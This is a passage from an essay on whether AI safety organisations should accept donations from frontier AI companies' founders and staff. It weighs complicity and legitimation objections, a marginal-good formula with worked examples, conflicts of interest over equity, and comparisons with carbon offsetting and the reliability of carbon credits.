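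The remaining complaint is that the charity benefits from a wrong. Unterreiner tests it on Ron Goode, an anti-smoking campaigner in the film *Thank You for Smoking*. A tobacco spokesman accuses Goode of wanting a teenage cancer patient to die because deaths bring in donations. Goode does benefit from the harm he opposes, but few people would think he should give back his salary. Unterreiner then imagines a second Goode, whose diary celebrates each rise in teenage deaths because it will pay for a holiday in Cancún. He concludes that benefiting is wrong when people choose to accept the benefit and aim mainly to enrich themselves. AI safety organisations are funded because AI is dangerous, whoever the donor is. On Unterreiner's account, an organisation that spends a founder's gift on testing models does nothing wrong, but one whose director wants the gift mainly for a larger salary resembles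 the second Goode.

Tom Parr has a different theory, which Unterreiner also summarises. Parr thinks that a benefit is tainted when the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it, because accepting it helps to complete the wrongdoer's plan. This would count against money from a founder who went into AI partly to fund AI safety, but not against money from one who wanted only to get rich and later gave the money away on a whim. That is a strange result, because if anything in the first founder's plan is immoral, it is building AI, and a charity that refuses the money frustrates only the good part of the plan, which is funding safety.

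Barry and Wiens offer a test closer to what critics have in mind. They think an innocent beneficiary acquires a duty to the victims only when keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. A beneficiary can sustain it by keeping something that belongs to the victim, such as a stolen car, or by keeping advantages that a continuing practice creates by violating people's rights, as men do in a law firm that unfairly blocks women's promotion. AI-derived money looks more like the second case. A safety organisation also takes the money knowingly, so it can't claim the innocence that Barry and Wiens assume. But unlike the men in the firm, it spends the benefit on trying to end the practice. Whether taking the money sustains the harm depends on how much it helps recruitment and salves consciences, and one organisation has a small effect on these at most.

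Even a charity that is complicit may have an excuse. Lepora and Goodin distinguish whether someone contributed to a wrong from whether the contribution was excusable as the lesser evil. A charity that would be complicit if it accepted a donation therefore needs to refuse only if accepting is also the greater evil, and judging that requires some weighing of consequences.

### Does the money make the industry look better?

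When a safety organisation takes money from a frontier AI company's people, it legitimises the company or the industry only if somebody thinks better of them as a result. That person could be a voter, a legislator, a graduate choosing a job or an employee wondering whether to leave. A gift that none of them hears about can't have this effect.

In his account of "safety-washing", Remmelt argues that appearing serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. He is criticising the companies' own safety teams, but outside groups could serve the same purpose. To test whether they do, researchers could describe an AI company to engineering students or legislative staff, randomly divided into three groups. They would tell the first group that a respected safety organisation accepts donations from the company's employees, tell the second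 that it refuses them, and not mention donations to the third. If students in the first group were more willing to work at the company than those in the third, or staff less keen to regulate it, accepting donations would be helping the company. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether refusing them hurt it.

The association can also damage a reputation. In *Ruthless Capitalists Can't Donate Their Way Out of Trouble Anymore*, an item from Georgetown University's GISME, a commentator on the Sacklers observes that a museum that accepts a donation may clean up the donor's reputation or dirty its own. When BP sponsored a portrait prize at London's National Portrait Gallery, a protester told Prospect it was "atrocious" for the company to cover itself up by investing in art. The gallery replied that BP's support had kept the exhibition free. The protests drew attention to the environmental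 damage that the sponsorship was supposedly hiding.

Something similar happened in 2026 to Blender, a free 3D graphics program. Blender announced that Anthropic was joining its development fund as a "Corporate Patron", and users objected. Blender apologised for not consulting its contributors first and decided to take the money as a single donation, without the membership. A reader commenting on GamingOnLinux's *Blender change the Anthropic AI funding deal* (2026) called the donation "dirty money gained through horrific means". Another was sorry that Blender had swapped a recurring donation for a one-off grant, which is worth less to a project that has to plan ahead.

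Blender dealt only with the problem of legitimation, as a museum does when it takes down a donor's name but keeps the money. Nothing in the episode suggests that anyone had begun to think better of Anthropic, though people who comment on a Linux gaming site aren't typical of the public and may have objected to AI for reasons other than its danger. Blender also isn't a safety organisation. An endorsement from a group known for warning about AI would be worth more to Anthropic than one from a graphics project, because it would address what people distrust about the company.

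Many safety organisations already give AI companies a more valuable kind of respectability by working with them. They test unreleased models, write papers with company researchers and lend their names to safety announcements. An organisation that does this but refuses an engineer's $5,000 because it would legitimise the industry has its priorities backwards. If it accepts the blood-money objection, it would also have to end the collaboration or explain why joint work is more acceptable than a donation. If its real worry is independence, it can better justify treating the two differently, just as an auditor has to work with a client but shouldn't accept presents from the client's staff.

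### Refusing the money together

Refusing a donation doesn't by itself punish the donor. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, lists an old argument for taking tainted money, that it is always good to separate bad people from their money. If an engineer hasn't yet donated her shares and would otherwise keep them, a charity that turns her away leaves her richer. If the shares are already in a donor-advised fund, she can't take them back, so they will go to another charity. The refusal doesn't directly cost the company any money in either case.

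If AI safety organisations jointly refused these donations, they might harm the AI industry by making it shameful to work in. Decades of campaigning did this to tobacco, and critics of AI point out that nothing comparable has happened to the AI industry. The best evidence on whether such campaigns work comes from divestment, in which investors sell their shares in an industry they object to. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa had little discernible effect on the value of companies with operations there. Other investors bought the shares that the boycotters sold.

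In past divestment campaigns, stigma seems to have had more effect than the sale of shares. In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) reviewed earlier campaigns against targets including tobacco and apartheid, and found that restrictive laws followed in almost every case. They expected divestment to hurt fossil fuel companies mainly through their reputations. But legislators already dislike the industries that attract such campaigns, and the campaigners were also lobbying for laws at the time. The record is consistent with stigma working, but it can't show how much refusing to own shares contributed.

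Refusing donations has less leverage than divestment in one respect: an investor who sells can at least hope to lower the share price, while a charity that declines a gift can usually only express disapproval. Museums that turned down the Sacklers could also withhold something the family presumably valued, its name on the wall. But donors to AI safety mostly want the research done, and the organisations can't withhold that without giving up work they want done just as much.

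A joint refusal would also be hard to sustain. After a newspaper alleged widespread sexual harassment at the 2018 Presidents Club charity dinner in London, some charities promised to return the club's donations, others said only that they would take no more, and others stayed silent. (The club's trustees called the allegations unsubstantiated.) According to Prospect, some charities that had promised to return money later changed their minds. Those charities were facing a public scandal, and the sums were often small. AI safety organisations would have to refuse far larger sums, and each refusal would leave more money for any organisation that accepted.

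An organisation that refuses such donations alone will probably have no measurable effect on the industry. The donor can give to another organisation instead, and nobody else will know of a private refusal. A public refusal can lead others to refuse, since divestment campaigns also began with a few institutions, but the organisation has to give up enough money for people to notice. A pause group that no AI donor would fund gives up nothing by refusing. If a leading evaluator publicly turned down $10 million from a founder, reporters and the founder's employees would ask why.

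The employees most likely to feel rebuked by a refusal are the ones who worry about AI, because colleagues who don't worry have no reason to offer a safety organisation money. If frontier companies do harm no matter who staffs them, driving out conscientious people would deprive the companies of talent and might slow them down. But if careful staff make the companies safer, as Carlsmith believes, driving them out would leave the work to people who care less.

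## The marginal-good argument

An engineer whose gift a charity turns down still has her shares, and most defences of accepting AI-derived money start from that fact. The marginal-good argument is the claim that an organisation should accept a gift when accepting it makes the world go better than refusing it would. In its simplest form it runs:

1. The wealth exists whether or not the organisation takes the gift.
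2. The organisation would use the money better than whoever would have it otherwise.
3. Accepting therefore does more good than refusing, so the organisation should accept.

The third step assumes that the gift won't damage the organisation's other work, and that the organisation ought to do whatever does the most good. Both assumptions are disputable.

A similar argument applies to donors' careers. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) discusses people who take lucrative but morally controversial jobs in order to give the pay away. One of his reasons for seriously considering such a job is that if somebody else would do the work anyway, declining it may prevent very little. A charity is in an easier position than such a person because it never does the controversial work.

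### Does the wealth exist anyway?

The first premise is hard to deny when donors have already made their money. A former researcher's shares have vested, the company has trained its models, and a charity that returns her cheque undoes neither. The premise is weaker for money that people have yet to make, since welcoming donations may encourage some engineers to stay in their jobs. It is nearly true of a single gift but less true of a policy the whole field follows.

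Money that people intend to give away may never reach a charity. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the same reporters that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". This strengthens the case for accepting donations. If rich people tend to put off giving, a donor who is ready to give today may not be ready again soon, and money that is refused could go ungiven.

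### What a refused gift would do

The second premise depends on what would happen to the money if the organisation refused it. A donor who cares about only one organisation might buy a house instead. A donor determined to fund AI safety would give to her second choice, which might be almost as good. If her second choice were a group that lobbies against regulating AI, refusing the gift could do harm. If she would otherwise buy malaria nets, whether the premise holds depends on how to compare saving children's lives now with slightly reducing the risk of a catastrophe, and sensible donors disagree about that.

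A pledge limits what donors can do with money that a safety organisation refuses. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post about joining the company had promised half of their equity to 501(c)(3) organisations, the American tax category for ordinary charities. The employee now thinks this may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good than the tax relief and company match are worth. If a safety organisation refuses money pledged this way, the donor can't spend it on a house or give it to a political campaign.

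Charities are poor judges of this premise. Nearly every director believes that her organisation would spend a grant better than its rivals would, and they can't all be right. A donor who has compared several organisations may know more. A charity can ask her what she would otherwise do with the money, though she may give a flattering answer.

Refusing a donation can also lose less funding than it seems to if another funder steps in. Suppose a foundation with no AI wealth replaces the gift and pays for it by dropping a grant to a biosecurity project, which the AI donor then funds. Both projects get the money they would have had anyway, and the safety organisation avoids the donation it was worried about. This works only if such a foundation exists and each funder is willing to support the other's project, and most large funders of AI safety have a stake in AI.

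### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has a budget *B* and a donor offers it a gift *G*. If it refuses, the money does a fraction *c* as much good elsewhere as it would have done with the organisation. If it accepts, it loses some credibility or independence, which cuts the value of all its work by a fraction *f*. Counting good in dollars spent at the organisation's usual effectiveness, accepting is better when

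(*B* + *G*)(1 − *f*) > *B* + *cG*

which rearranges to

*f* < *G*(1 − *c*) / (*B* + *G*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the budget is $5 million, the gift is $1 million and *c* is 0.6. If the organisation refuses, the total good is worth $5.6 million, with $5 million coming from its own work and $0.6 million from wherever the gift goes instead. If it accepts, the total is $6 million minus the damage. It should therefore accept if the damage is less than $0.4 million, which is about 6.7% of the $6 million its work would be worth.

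The limit changes a great deal with the other two numbers. For the same $5 million organisation it is:

| Good the money would do elsewhere (*c*) | $100,000 gift | $1 million gift | $5 million gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 13.3% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5% |

If *c* is 1 or more, the money would do at least as much good elsewhere, so the organisation has nothing to gain by accepting it. If *c* is negative, because the money would otherwise pay for something harmful, the limit rises. At −0.5, accepting $1 million could be justified even if it reduced the value of the organisation's work by up to a quarter.

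The table seems to favour large gifts, but large gifts probably do more damage too. The limit is (1 − *c*) multiplied by the gift's share of the enlarged budget. If damage also rises in proportion to that share, the decision depends only on *c* and the rate of damage, not on the gift's size.

Damage may not rise so evenly. A headline reporting that an AI watchdog takes Anthropic money could appear after the first thousand dollars. If that headline reduced the organisation's value by 2% whatever the amount given, then with *c* at 0.6, gifts would be worth taking only once they totalled about $260,000. An organisation in this position should refuse a few small cheques but might accept a large one. If the danger is instead that staff will fear losing a major donor, small gifts are nearly harmless, and the risk becomes serious when one source pays a large part of the salaries. These risks require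 opposite policies, so an organisation needs to know which one it faces before it limits the size of gifts.

### Evaluators and laboratories

Two organisations with the same budget and the same offer have the same limit, but one may reach it after a much smaller loss of trust. Suppose news of the gift leads a tenth of an organisation's audience to stop trusting it. Outsiders mostly have to take an evaluator's judgments on trust, since they can't repeat its tests on an unreleased model. Losing the trust of a tenth of its audience therefore reduces its value by roughly a tenth, which is over the 6.7% limit. A technical laboratory publishes methods that other scientists can check. If only a fifth of its value depends on trust, the same loss of trust reduces its value by 2%, and it should accept the gift.

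An evaluator can also lose work all at once. Anthropic has a rule against reviewers with a financial interest in the company. If that rule were extended to evaluators that accept donations from Anthropic staff, and the lost reviews accounted for 30% of the value of the evaluator's work, a gift would have to exceed $15 million, three times the evaluator's annual budget, to make up for the loss.

In both cases *f* includes what outsiders believe as well as how the money affects the work. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* is about the second danger, that donations from an AI company's employees could become the main funding for the organisations meant to oversee that company. An organisation can estimate the loss of trust by asking the officials and journalists who use its reports, but it will find it much harder to tell whether its own judgment has shifted.

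### Carlsmith's shares

Carlsmith had to weigh donations against bias in his own case, because part of his pay at Anthropic would be equity. His post acknowledged that shares could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, arguing that someone who helps to shape and assess Claude should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, and that it was greatest for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence over decisions such as dropping out of the race. He thought refusing equity would remove much of the conflict, though an employee on a cash salary may still be afraid of making trouble.

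He decided to accept the shares for now. He wrote that the amount was too large to turn down casually, partly because of what he could donate. He guessed that many people with effective altruist views should be glad, on balance, that Anthropic's staff, including some leaders and safety researchers, had not refused equity, though he added that this would depend on how much they actually gave away and to whom. He also said that he valued the money for his own security and his family, and that he might give up the shares later if his role or his view of the costs changed.

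His reasoning has the same structure as the marginal-good argument and the same gap. The gifts that are supposed to justify the conflict of interest come later, while the conflict begins as soon as he has a claim to the shares. If the gifts are small or badly chosen, staff at the company will have had a financial reason to keep going and the world will have got little in return. A charity is better placed because it receives the money before it has to live with the consequences, unless it budgets around shares that a donor has promised but not transferred.

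Another Anthropic employee replied that personal equity hardly mattered, because the causes they care about stand to receive far more from colleagues. Without any shares, the employee would still have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. By the same logic, a safety organisation that refuses one gift may remain almost as biased as before, because its collaborators, its future grants and the field it believes in all depend on the same fortune. Refusing would still help its credibility, since outsiders can see who funds an organisation but not what it hopes for. The employee also reported never noticing the money affect their decisions at work. A reader objected that people are often unaware of what influences them, and the employee acknowledged the risk.

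### How much of the money will do good anyway?

An organisation's refusal matters less the more AI wealth will reach useful safety work without its help. In 2026, before Anthropic's listing, an online author estimated this amount for the company by dividing its shares among three groups of owners. The author guessed that founders owned about 10% of the company and would spend 17% of their holdings on good AI safety work, and that staff owned about 24% and would donate 14% of theirs well. Investors owned the remaining 66%, but the author guessed that only about a twentieth of that belonged to people who fund AI safety, who would give 70% of it well. On these guesses, about 7.5% of the company would go to good safety work, which the author rounded down to 7%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $105 billion.

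The author called these quick guesses and advised readers not to defer to them. Another guess was that the total for AI safety would be about $40 billion. The figure for investors is especially uncertain because it depends on a handful of people. If they gave 35% of their stake well instead of 70%, the total would fall by more than $15 billion.

Critics disputed whether the donations would do good more than they disputed the arithmetic. One argued that Anthropic's owners are too optimistic about surviving advanced AI without a pause, and will mostly fund inoffensive research of the kind AI companies already do. Another reader replied that Anthropic's leaders would welcome slightly slower progress, citing the company's statement that it would be good to have the option to slow down or pause. The critic answered that the company's behaviour looked more like placating safety advocates while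 continuing to race. Transformer reports a similar prediction from an effective altruist forum, that donors inside the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If the critics are right, the useful share is well below 7%.

Founders have promised 80% of their equity, and the estimate is that 17% of their equity will go to good safety work, so about a fifth of the promised money would fund work a safety organisation considers good. The ratio for staff is almost the same. If a refused gift went back into the donor's general giving, *c* would be about 0.2 by a safety organisation's standards, and the limit in the $1 million example would be 13.3%. But a donor who approaches a safety organisation has shown an interest in safety and would probably give to another safety group instead, so *c* for that gift is likely to be well above 0.2.

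The argument also depends on how fast the field can spend new money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models funding from two sources, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. In its central case, the funding available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of it that year. The field doesn't catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has been held back or put into building capacity. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its starting point is disputable. It puts the field's 2025 funding at $0.22 billion, while other estimates for 2026 range from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, probably mostly because they count different things as AI safety. If the field is already several times larger than the model assumes, it could absorb the money sooner.

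### What a dollar is worth now

The formula treats every dollar as equally useful, which stops being true if donations are about to rise sharply. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, illustrated this with a donor who has $200,000 to give to a charity that expects $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. If the donor splits the money evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 this year instead raises this year's budget by another 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%. Organisations also need time to hire and train people, so early money can prepare them to use later money well.

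*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* extends the point to donors who would rather invest first. A billion dollars might be half of this year's philanthropic funding in its field. If the donor waits until her money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI fortunes will have grown tenfold too, and her $10 billion could be 1% of a trillion-dollar yearly total. This comparison assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the funding, so it exaggerates the loss from waiting if some later projects are expensive and important.

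Commenters gave Kaufman several reasons for doubt. Michael Dickens put the chance that Anthropic would never go public at 50%, but the company listed in November 2026. Nick Laing expected many newly rich employees to find reasons to keep their money, which nobody can yet rule out because so many of their shares are still locked up. Vasco Grilo pointed out that large funders can also anticipate the new donations, so they should already be spending their own money sooner. If they shift enough of it, a dollar will do about as much good in either year. David Manheim thought the effect would vary by cause, with little new money for groups such as PauseAI.

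The inflow can strengthen an organisation's case for accepting a donation early and weaken it later. Money received in early 2027 may be unusually valuable, because most of the organisation's peers will still be short of funds. By 2028 the good organisations may all have plenty, and an extra dollar would then do about as much good at one as at another. Suppose an additional dollar does half as much good at the organisation as its average dollar, and 45% as much elsewhere. The $1 million gift is then worth only $50,000 more at the organisation than elsewhere, and a 1% loss of credibility outweighs that difference.

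So the case for accepting could be weakest when the offers are largest. An organisation with projects that nobody else can run is an exception, because the money it turns down might go unspent for years. Pause campaigners are another, if Manheim is right that the wave of donations won't reach them.

### What the sum leaves out

The most basic question the argument omits is whether the organisation's work helps at all. If Remmelt is right that technical safety research does net harm, giving a laboratory more money makes things worse, and a scandal that reduced its influence would improve them. Even moderate doubt matters. Suppose the work has a 70% chance of doing the good its staff expect and a 30% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is then 40% of what the staff believe. A malaria charity that reliably does 60% as much good as the staff expect from their own work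 would do 1.5 times as much expected good as the organisation, so *c* is 1.5 and the organisation should refuse the donation.

The calculation also leaves out time. Suppose the organisation takes $1 million once, but the suspicion lasts for five years. The limit then falls from 6.7% to about 1.5%, because one gift has to make up for five years of damaged work. If the donor gives $1 million every year, the limit returns to 6.7%, but the organisation comes to employ people whose jobs depend on her. She knows that refusing her money in the fourth year would mean dismissing them, which is much harder than never having hired them.

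Donors' funding can also stop suddenly. This happened to charities in the effective altruist movement in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud and its Future Fund could not pay promised grants. Kaufman told Transformer that gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face the clawbacks that followed FTX, even if the whole industry crashed. Charities could then keep the money they had already received, but a crash could still leave them unable to pay the next year's salaries.

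Existing supporters may leave when the new money arrives, some out of disgust and others because they think the organisation no longer needs them. In the $1 million example, with no damage to credibility, losing $400,000 from other donors would cancel the gain if that money did no good elsewhere. If those donors gave it to causes 60% as useful, the organisation could lose up to $1 million from them before accepting did more harm than good.

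The calculation also leaves out effects on other organisations. If a well-known evaluator accepts a gift and legislators become a little more suspicious of every safety group, the other groups are harmed too. A 1% loss of value across groups with combined budgets of $50 million is worth $500,000, which is more than the $400,000 that the evaluator could gain. But a refused donor may give to another evaluator and cause the same suspicion, so the calculation has to include the damage that could follow from either accepting or refusing.

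Each of these additions is easy to write down but needs another guess, and the organisation making the guesses wants the money. MacAskill (2017), in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, argues that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to choose a career that directly does significant harm, even if its benefits seem greater. Accepting a donation rarely does direct and significant harm, so that presumption doesn't carry over to gifts, but the warning about benefits that merely seem greater does. A charity whose figure is 6%, against a limit of 6.7%, has learned little more than that the decision is close.

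### George the chemist

Some people would object to the calculation even if all its numbers were right. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave them their best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist who needs work to support his family, and an older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. According to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, George should take the job.

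Williams thought that this answer misses something about George. His opposition to the weapons is a commitment he has built his life around, but utilitarianism treats it as one more preference to weigh. Under utilitarianism, he must "just step aside from his own project and decision" whenever other people's plans change which choice would do the most good. This integrity objection relies on a difference between what George does and what he fails to prevent. If the other man makes the weapons, George has not made them by failing to stop him.

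George's case resembles a charity's in one way, since refusing leaves the money to someone who may use it worse. But George would have to make weapons, while a safety laboratory that takes an AI founder's money would carry on doing safety research. A closer comparison would be a weapons manufacturer offering to pay George to work on disarmament. He might still find the money repellent, but the job would let him act on his opposition to weapons. The integrity objection is therefore weak for most technical organisations, unless the gift changes what they work on.

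Williams's point has more force for a campaign whose central message is that nobody should be doing this work or getting rich from it. Such a group could accept that a founder's $1 million would buy a great deal of campaigning and still refuse it, because living on that money would contradict the group's message. A defender of the calculation might answer that *f* already includes the effects of this contradiction, since supporters will notice, volunteers will leave, and the group will lose influence. That may all be true, but Williams's point would still hold if nobody noticed. A group that has promised its members never to take AI money has a further reason of this kind to refuse, since a promise still binds when breaking it would do slightly more good.

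Constraints like these need not be absolute. In Williams's companion example, Pedro will kill twenty prisoners unless Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will live. Williams conceded that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but denied that this was obvious or that the numbers were all Jim had to consider. Carlsmith's defence of safety researchers at harmful companies also allows for exceptions. He thinks the good their work does doesn't settle whether it is permissible, but his intuition is that it is permissible for some of those he knows. An organisation that shares his intuition about the researchers will find it hard to argue that accepting their donations is forbidden, because a recipient is further from the alleged wrong than they are.

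## The comparison with carbon offsets

Moral offsetting means paying for a good meant to cancel a harm one causes, as when a traveller takes a long flight and then pays for tree planting. People arguing about donations of AI-derived money sometimes compare them with carbon offsets, but they use the comparison to support two different claims.

An engineer at a frontier AI company might admit that her work adds to the danger but say that her donations to AI safety fully offset what she adds. Or she might reason like a reformer who fits filters to coal plants. He knows that the plants will keep running whatever he does, and he thinks filtered smoke is better than unfiltered smoke, but he doesn't claim that the filters make coal harmless. Similarly, she would claim only that AI development will continue without her and that it will go better if somebody pays for safety research.

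A charity can accept either donation without agreeing with the donor. If the engineer believes that her $10,000 has cancelled out a year's harm, the charity can spend the money on testing models while thinking she is wrong. It would endorse her claim only by repeating it, for example in a letter telling her that her year at the company was now "risk neutral". The reformer's claim matters more to the charity's decision, because it is a version of the marginal-good argument. The claim is weaker if people could act together to stop something that no one person can stop.

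The charity still has a reason to care whether offsets work, since the engineer could stay in a harmful job because of a mistaken belief that they do.

### Can an offset prevent the harm?

The philosopher John Broome defended carbon offsets in *Climate Matters* (2012), writing that "if you successfully offset all your emissions, you do no harm by emissions". Every tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate, so a traveller who adds a tonne to the air and removes a tonne seems to leave everyone as they were. MacAskill defended offsets for the same reason in 2015.

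The main reply is *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (2024), by John, Askell and Wilkinson. Amanda Askell was a researcher at Anthropic by then, but she and her co-authors were already presenting the work in 2017, before the company existed. The paper is about climate and doesn't discuss AI.

John and colleagues distinguish four things that people call offsetting. Suppose Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches it, he has prevented the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he has compensated her. He could instead donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which spares other people a similar injury, or to UNICEF, which helps other people in a different way. Broome's defence requires a carbon offset to be like catching the brick, but John and colleagues think it is like donating to the bricklayers' charity.

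Their reason is that weather is chaotic, a point they take from Broome's own later work. Burning fuel over the Atlantic in May and planting trees in the Congo Basin in June set off different chains of events in the atmosphere. Decades later, typhoons form at different times and in different places than if the traveller had stayed at home and planted nothing. The traveller has therefore harmed the people who die as a result and helped those who would otherwise have died.

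That makes her uncomfortably like Marvin in the paper's Arsonist's Indulgence case. Marvin enjoys arson, so he burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then donates enough to fire safety in poor countries to prevent at least as many deaths. Hardly anyone would say that the donation made the fire permissible.

A defender of offsets can answer that the traveller, unlike Marvin, leaves nobody facing a higher risk. She can't know whom her flight will harm or whom her trees will save, so she only raises everyone's risk slightly and then lowers it again. John and colleagues respond with Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians. She regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, but she still seems to have done something terrible.

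Donations to AI safety fit the defence based on risk better than carbon offsets do. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the engineer's gift protects the same people her work endangers. Suppose her work raises everyone's chance of dying by one in a billion and her gift lowers it by the same amount. Nobody dies in someone else's place, as may happen when Carolina's vest saves one civilian and her bullet kills another. The engineer still hasn't caught the brick, since her work could turn out to cause the catastrophe. But the complaint that she has swapped one set of victims for another is weak here, though it still applies to narrower harms. For example, a writer whose books the company copied gets nothing from a gift to an evaluator.

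Timing is a bigger problem for an engineer who donates to offset her work. Elson (2024), in *Carbon offsets and shifting harms*, defends offsets by arguing that moving harm from some people to others need not be unjust if total harm doesn't rise. A reply, *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024), points out that the delay between emitting and offsetting can itself raise the risk. The engineer's work may go into a model that her company releases this year, while the shares that pay for her offset stay locked up until next year and then sit in a donor-advised fund.

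### Wrongs that a donation can't cancel

John and colleagues also argue against any offset that helps people other than the victims. Suppose that a small wrong, such as giving a colleague a paper cut, becomes permissible if the culprit then makes a suitable donation. A slightly worse wrong should then be permissible too, perhaps for a larger donation, since it would be arbitrary to draw a line between two acts that are almost equally bad. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a large enough donation would make it permissible for Marvin to burn down the house, or even for someone to commit murder.

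Someone could object that murder is in a class of its own, far worse than any lesser wrong. John and colleagues reply that acts that risk killing someone fill the gap between murder and lesser wrongs. An act with a 1% chance of killing someone is less bad than one with a 2% chance, and so on up to certainty. They conclude that no donation of this kind makes even a minor wrong permissible.

Many people will not accept so strong a conclusion. A similar chain of small steps seems to prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed, and most people respond that a heap differs from a few grains even if nobody can say exactly where the line is. Still, a reader who thinks that some wrongs can be offset and others can't would probably count a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone among those that can't. It is harder to decide whether one engineer's tiny share of that risk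 can be offset.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people can offset actions that make the world worse, but not actions that break the moral rules a community depends on for trust. On his view, the owner of a power plant that emits a million tonnes of carbon a year can make up for it by preventing 1.1 million tonnes elsewhere. But someone who spits in a stranger's face can't make up for it by donating to a fund against spitting, although spitting does far less damage.

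Most people don't yet think working for an AI company breaks a moral rule, so it would belong in the same category as the power plant. But most communities have a rule against putting strangers in serious danger without their consent, and the critics say AI companies break it.

Alexander thinks people can offset eating meat, but he concedes that a meat-eater may be undermining activists who are trying to make meat as shocking as murder, and that donating to offset the harm to animals doesn't undo this. Pause campaigners are trying to establish a similar taboo against building frontier AI, so they would undermine their own campaign if they told donors that a gift made up for that work. A technical laboratory with no such aim wouldn't have this problem.

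None of these writers thinks that an offender should keep the money. John and colleagues say that someone who takes an unnecessary flight may be obliged to donate afterwards, even though the flight is still wrong. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) concludes that people should offset their emissions but that avoiding them is morally better. If that is right, an engineer may owe a donation even though it doesn't absolve her, and a charity can accept it on that understanding.

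John and colleagues also argue that most theories that judge actions by their results reject offsetting, because the traveller could stay at home and donate anyway. They make an exception for people who can afford the donation only because of the harmful act, such as someone who flies to a business meeting that earns her a fortune. They expect such cases to be rare, and doubt that these are offsetting rather than a choice of the lesser evil.

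Such cases may be rare among air travellers, but they are normal among AI donors. An engineer who gives away $5 million in shares could not have done so on a university salary. She has to argue that her work and her gift together are better than neither, rather than that the gift returns the world to how it was. Whether they are better depends on how much harm the work does and how much good the money does.

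### How many carbon credits are real?

A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that someone has removed from the air or kept out of it. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. These projects had produced credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. It estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

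The share of credits that represented real emission reductions was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, 25% for preventing deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The researchers found no statistically significant reduction for wind power or improved forest management. At the overall share of 16%, a traveller with typical credits would have to buy more than six to cancel one tonne. Brookings (2026), which cites the same estimate, warns that credits sold as equivalent often differ greatly in what they achieve.

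*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reviews the research and finds that the most widely used offset programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. Perverse incentives are part of the cause. Under one international scheme, factories produced more of certain waste gases than ever before once they could earn credits for destroying them. Host countries in that scheme also chose and paid the auditors. In a random sample of projects, 77% of those approved by the largest auditing firm rested on implausible claims that they needed the credits to go ahead, compared with 12% of those approved by the other firms.

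Forest projects usually overstate their effect by exaggerating how much forest would have been lost without them. A developer predicts that loggers are about to clear a forest, protects it, and sells credits for all the trees still standing, including those that nobody was going to cut down. In April 2026 researchers led by the University of Cambridge reported on 44 such projects, which had issued almost eleven times as many credits as they should have. But four in five had protected some forest, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, and nine projects accounted for much of the excess.

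A forest project can therefore do real good even if the people who buy its credits are wrong to call themselves carbon neutral. The same could be true of an AI safety organisation and its donors. Romm and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the "contribution claim", which the University of Oxford's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025) describes as paying for a project while remaining responsible for one's own emissions. An AI safety organisation could treat every donation this way, thanking the engineer for funding its research and saying nothing about her job.

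### Would a safety donation pass the same tests?

Carbon researchers ask whether a reduction in emissions is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the payment. They also ask whether the project has estimated the reduction cautiously, whether the reduction is permanent, whether two people are claiming it, and whether the project merely moves the emissions elsewhere. A donor who claims that her gift cancels the harm from her work would have to show that the gift meets the same tests.

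If she pays for a researcher whom another foundation would have hired anyway, the research isn't additional. That will become more common if AI wealth grows faster than the field can spend it, as it does from 2028 in Chuzeville's scenario. She also can't count money she would have given in any case. If she already gave 10% of her salary when she taught mathematics, only what she gives beyond that could count towards offsetting her new job.

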